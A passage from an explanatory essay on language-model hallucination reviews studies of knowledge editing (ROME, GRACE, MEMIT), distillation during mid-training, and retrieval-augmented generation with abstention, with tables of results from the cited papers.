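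Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting false facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer still had the higher probability.

| Model and method | Original prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects preserved |
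|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning a model on one fact damaged many related facts, while ROME left most of them unchanged. But an edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit.

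One of the false facts was that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The researchers had inserted neither claim. The model had described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer before the edit, and still placed him in astronomy afterward. An edit about Curie is supposed to leave the model's output about Millikan unchanged, so ROME succeeded by its own standard. But it left an existing hallucination in place and gave the model a new premise from which to invent details.

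### Edits work in the wrong place too

Meng and colleagues took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that the model stores facts there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing results with the success of ROME edits at nine layers.

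Edits worked at almost every layer tested, although an edit that has to reach the stored fact should work best where tracing finds that fact. On average, edits achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

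The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. In each case, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original stored fact was faulty. GPT-J answered all 652 prompts correctly before the edits, so the edits overrode facts that were intact. An edit that corrects a hallucination could likewise override the tendency to give a wrong answer without fixing its cause.

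### Edits to real hallucinations

Tests of editing often include questions that the model could already answer. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B scored between 37% and 61% on three standard test sets before any editing. So they built a new test from Wikidata facts, keeping only the questions each model got wrong. They collected between 12,619 and 14,366 hallucinations for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tried seven editing methods on about 2,000 hallucinations per model.

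One form of fine-tuning, which scored about 100% on the older sets, corrected only about 60% of the hallucinations in two of the models. The two most successful methods leave the original parameters unchanged. GRACE stores corrections in a separate lookup table attached to one layer, and in-context editing puts the correct fact in the prompt.

Most of the methods did much worse when Huang and colleagues asked anything other than the exact question they had corrected. In one example, the correction replaces Ilya Sutskever with Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist. A model that had absorbed the correction should also change the chief scientist's birthplace from Russia to Poland. On questions that required this kind of extra step, in-context editing improved accuracy slightly, and most of the other methods reduced it. On rewordings, yes-or-no questions and other questions about the same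 fact, only in-context editing improved accuracy more than slightly, and GRACE reduced it.

Edits also changed answers they should have left alone, such as the name of OpenAI's chief executive. In Llama 3 and Mistral, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged. Some of the original answers may have been wrong, so not every change was necessarily harmful, but correcting one fact about a subject evidently changed many other answers about it. When a user insisted that a corrected answer was wrong, models often abandoned corrections made by the two methods that preserve the parameters, while Llama 3 and Mistral mostly kept those made by ROME.

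Before editing, the models could sometimes answer a reworded version of a question they had got wrong. As with the errors that Kim and colleagues corrected by rewording, the models sometimes had the fact stored but failed to retrieve it. Editing such a fact may add a new way to retrieve it without fixing the old one.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues later developed MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. But Huang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found problems with editing: Gupta and colleagues reported that editing at scale leads to "gradual and catastrophic forgetting", and Yang and colleagues reported that even a few edits can make a model collapse. Another objection, a practical one, is that repairing a model fact by fact requires the editor to know which questions the model gets wrong and what the right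 answers are. Someone who has that list could put it in a database for the model to consult.

### A training target that changes what a model recalls

Developers can also influence stored knowledge while the model is still learning it. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained copies of one model on the same text with different targets. Some copies continued with ordinary next-token prediction. In distillation, part of the target is instead the set of probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token:

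loss = (1 − α) × next-token loss + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities

The student model, OLMo 2 1B, had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. He and colleagues trained it on 60 billion more in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After training with next-token prediction alone, it answered an average of 30.3% of questions correctly across three factual test sets. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and α set to 0.5, that average was 29.0%, but average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 10 points higher than with next-token prediction alone.

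The researchers trace the loss to the teacher's uncertainty about obscure facts. By the start of mid-training, the student could produce the first token of the answer for 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but for only 5% of those it was least certain about. The teacher could therefore give little guidance on most of the facts the student still had to learn.

A simplified calculation shows how this weakens learning. Suppose the next token in the text is "Boardwalk", and the student gives it a probability of 5% and the teacher 10%. Next-token training raises the token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. With α at 0.5, the amount is instead proportional to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 0.50. He and colleagues likewise measured a learning signal about half as strong as normal for the facts on which the teacher was least certain.

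The text and the number of parameters were the same, so this is evidence that the training objective affects which facts a model can recall. The effect is small, and it differs from the one Kalai and colleagues describe, in which the objective makes a model guess when it lacks the answer. After fine-tuning, the two models scored 27.5% and 27.4%, and a model distilled from a larger teacher scored 28.4%. Fine-tuning lowered the recall of the model trained only on next-token prediction by nearly 3 points, a larger drop than distillation had caused, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning can disturb stored facts.

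When He and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities only for the 20% of tokens where the teacher was most certain, recall after mid-training was only slightly better, at 29.3%, but reasoning accuracy rose by almost 9 points more. They counted correct answers but not abstentions, so the experiment doesn't test Schulman's prediction that small models trained on larger models' answers would hallucinate more.

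### Putting the fact in front of the model

Instead of changing the parameters, a developer can have the system search for relevant text and add it to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) lists public web pages, private documents and databases of linked facts among the possible sources.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Mistral 7B with two sets of questions that often require combining several facts. They also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples with retrieved text. In one version, every example gave the right answer. In another, they changed the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of the examples, chosen because the retrieved text was inadequate. The table gives percentages.

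| Mistral 7B | Musique: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
| Retrieved text | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Retrieved text, fine-tuned on right answers | 31.4 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
| Retrieved text, fine-tuned with some abstentions | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

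The HotpotQA results fit the storage account's prediction well. Retrieval added 14.6 right answers per hundred questions and removed 16.2 wrong ones. On Musique, it added 22.2 right answers but removed only 4.2 wrong ones, and abstentions fell by 18. Retrieval therefore made the model much more accurate on Musique without making it much less prone to false statements.

Joren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated abstention, and that adding examples of "I don't know" restored very little of it. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that imitation is a poor way to teach a model when to abstain. However, Joren and colleagues warn that their training was unstable and that results varied greatly between saved copies of the model.

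### When the text does not contain the answer

A retrieved page can mention everything in a question and still not answer it. Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so a system can apply it without already having the right answer.

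This separates two causes of error. If a model answers wrongly even though the text is sufficient, missing knowledge is not the cause. If the text is insufficient and the model has not stored the answer, it should abstain, and a wrong answer shows that it was too ready to answer. The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand; 63 came with sufficient text and 52 did not. The table gives the results as percentages.

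| Model | Sufficient text: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient text: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

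With insufficient text, the two Gemini models got nearly the same share of questions right, so they seem to have known about equally little. But the larger one answered 21 of 52 questions wrongly and the smaller one 10, a difference that lack of knowledge cannot explain. This sample is too small to measure the difference precisely. The two OpenAI models showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, with similar accuracy but very different error rates.

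Sufficient text did not eliminate wrong answers either. Of the 63 questions with sufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to answer 10 correctly and abstained on only one of those 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 9 and abstained on 7 of those.

On larger, standard sets of questions, the leading models answered 35% to 62% correctly even when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to facts the models had learned in pretraining, and the rest to other causes, such as yes-or-no questions and lucky guesses about ambiguous ones. On these sets, models also tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. They mostly abstained on the hand-labelled questions with insufficient text, so their readiness to answer evidently depends on the kind of question.

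Retrieval can make a model abstain less. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without retrieved text to 18.6% with it, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Abstaining less is appropriate when the text supplies the answer, and the 100% rate probably comes from questions about changing events, which a model without current documents has good reason not to answer. But the researchers suspect that any retrieved text makes a model more confident. The recognition account would explain this well, since text containing the right names could make a question seem familiar without answering it. A fair test would compare abstention on the same questions with no text and with insufficient text.

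A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would withhold many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from the model's stated confidence and a second model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient. Compared with using confidence alone, abstaining when the predicted risk was high raised the share of given answers that were right by 2% to 10% in the better cases, but made no difference for Gemma on Musique. The method leaves the main model unchanged and uses the classifier's prediction to decide when to abstain.

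A system can also search again when the text it first retrieves is insufficient. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the server used in a project. The first document contains only the server's ID, so the system looks up that ID in another database. Repeated searching reduces the number of questions with insufficient text, but the model must still abstain or guess when no document the system can reach contains the fact.

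### The next unknown fact

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer models appear to use supplied facts well. In Hu and colleagues' tests, giving the models profiles of the two scientists eliminated the errors in most conditions. Those profiles contained the facts needed to choose, so the tests don't show what the same models do when a document lacks facts they need.

Changing the reward can reduce errors whether or not a model has retrieved documents. After training with Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward, Llama made nearly as few errors without the documents as with them, presumably because it had learned to decline most of the questions it would have answered wrongly.

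Supplying or correcting facts often removes hallucinations about those facts, which confirms that missing or inaccessible knowledge is one cause of hallucination. Neither editing nor retrieval has been shown to make a model abstain more often when it lacks other facts. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit with their method, the model "will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence".

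Researchers could directly measure whether editing some facts changes how often a model abstains on others. They could take 1,000 people whose birthdays a model gets wrong, correct 500 of the dates, and ask about the other 500 before and after the edits. The storage account gives no reason to expect more abstentions in the second group. Schulman's argument about fine-tuning suggests there might be fewer, since every edit trains the model to give a specific date for a person it knows little about. Huang and colleagues' scores count right answers and unchanged answers, so a model could get a perfect score for its edits even if it had become more likely to guess about the other 500.
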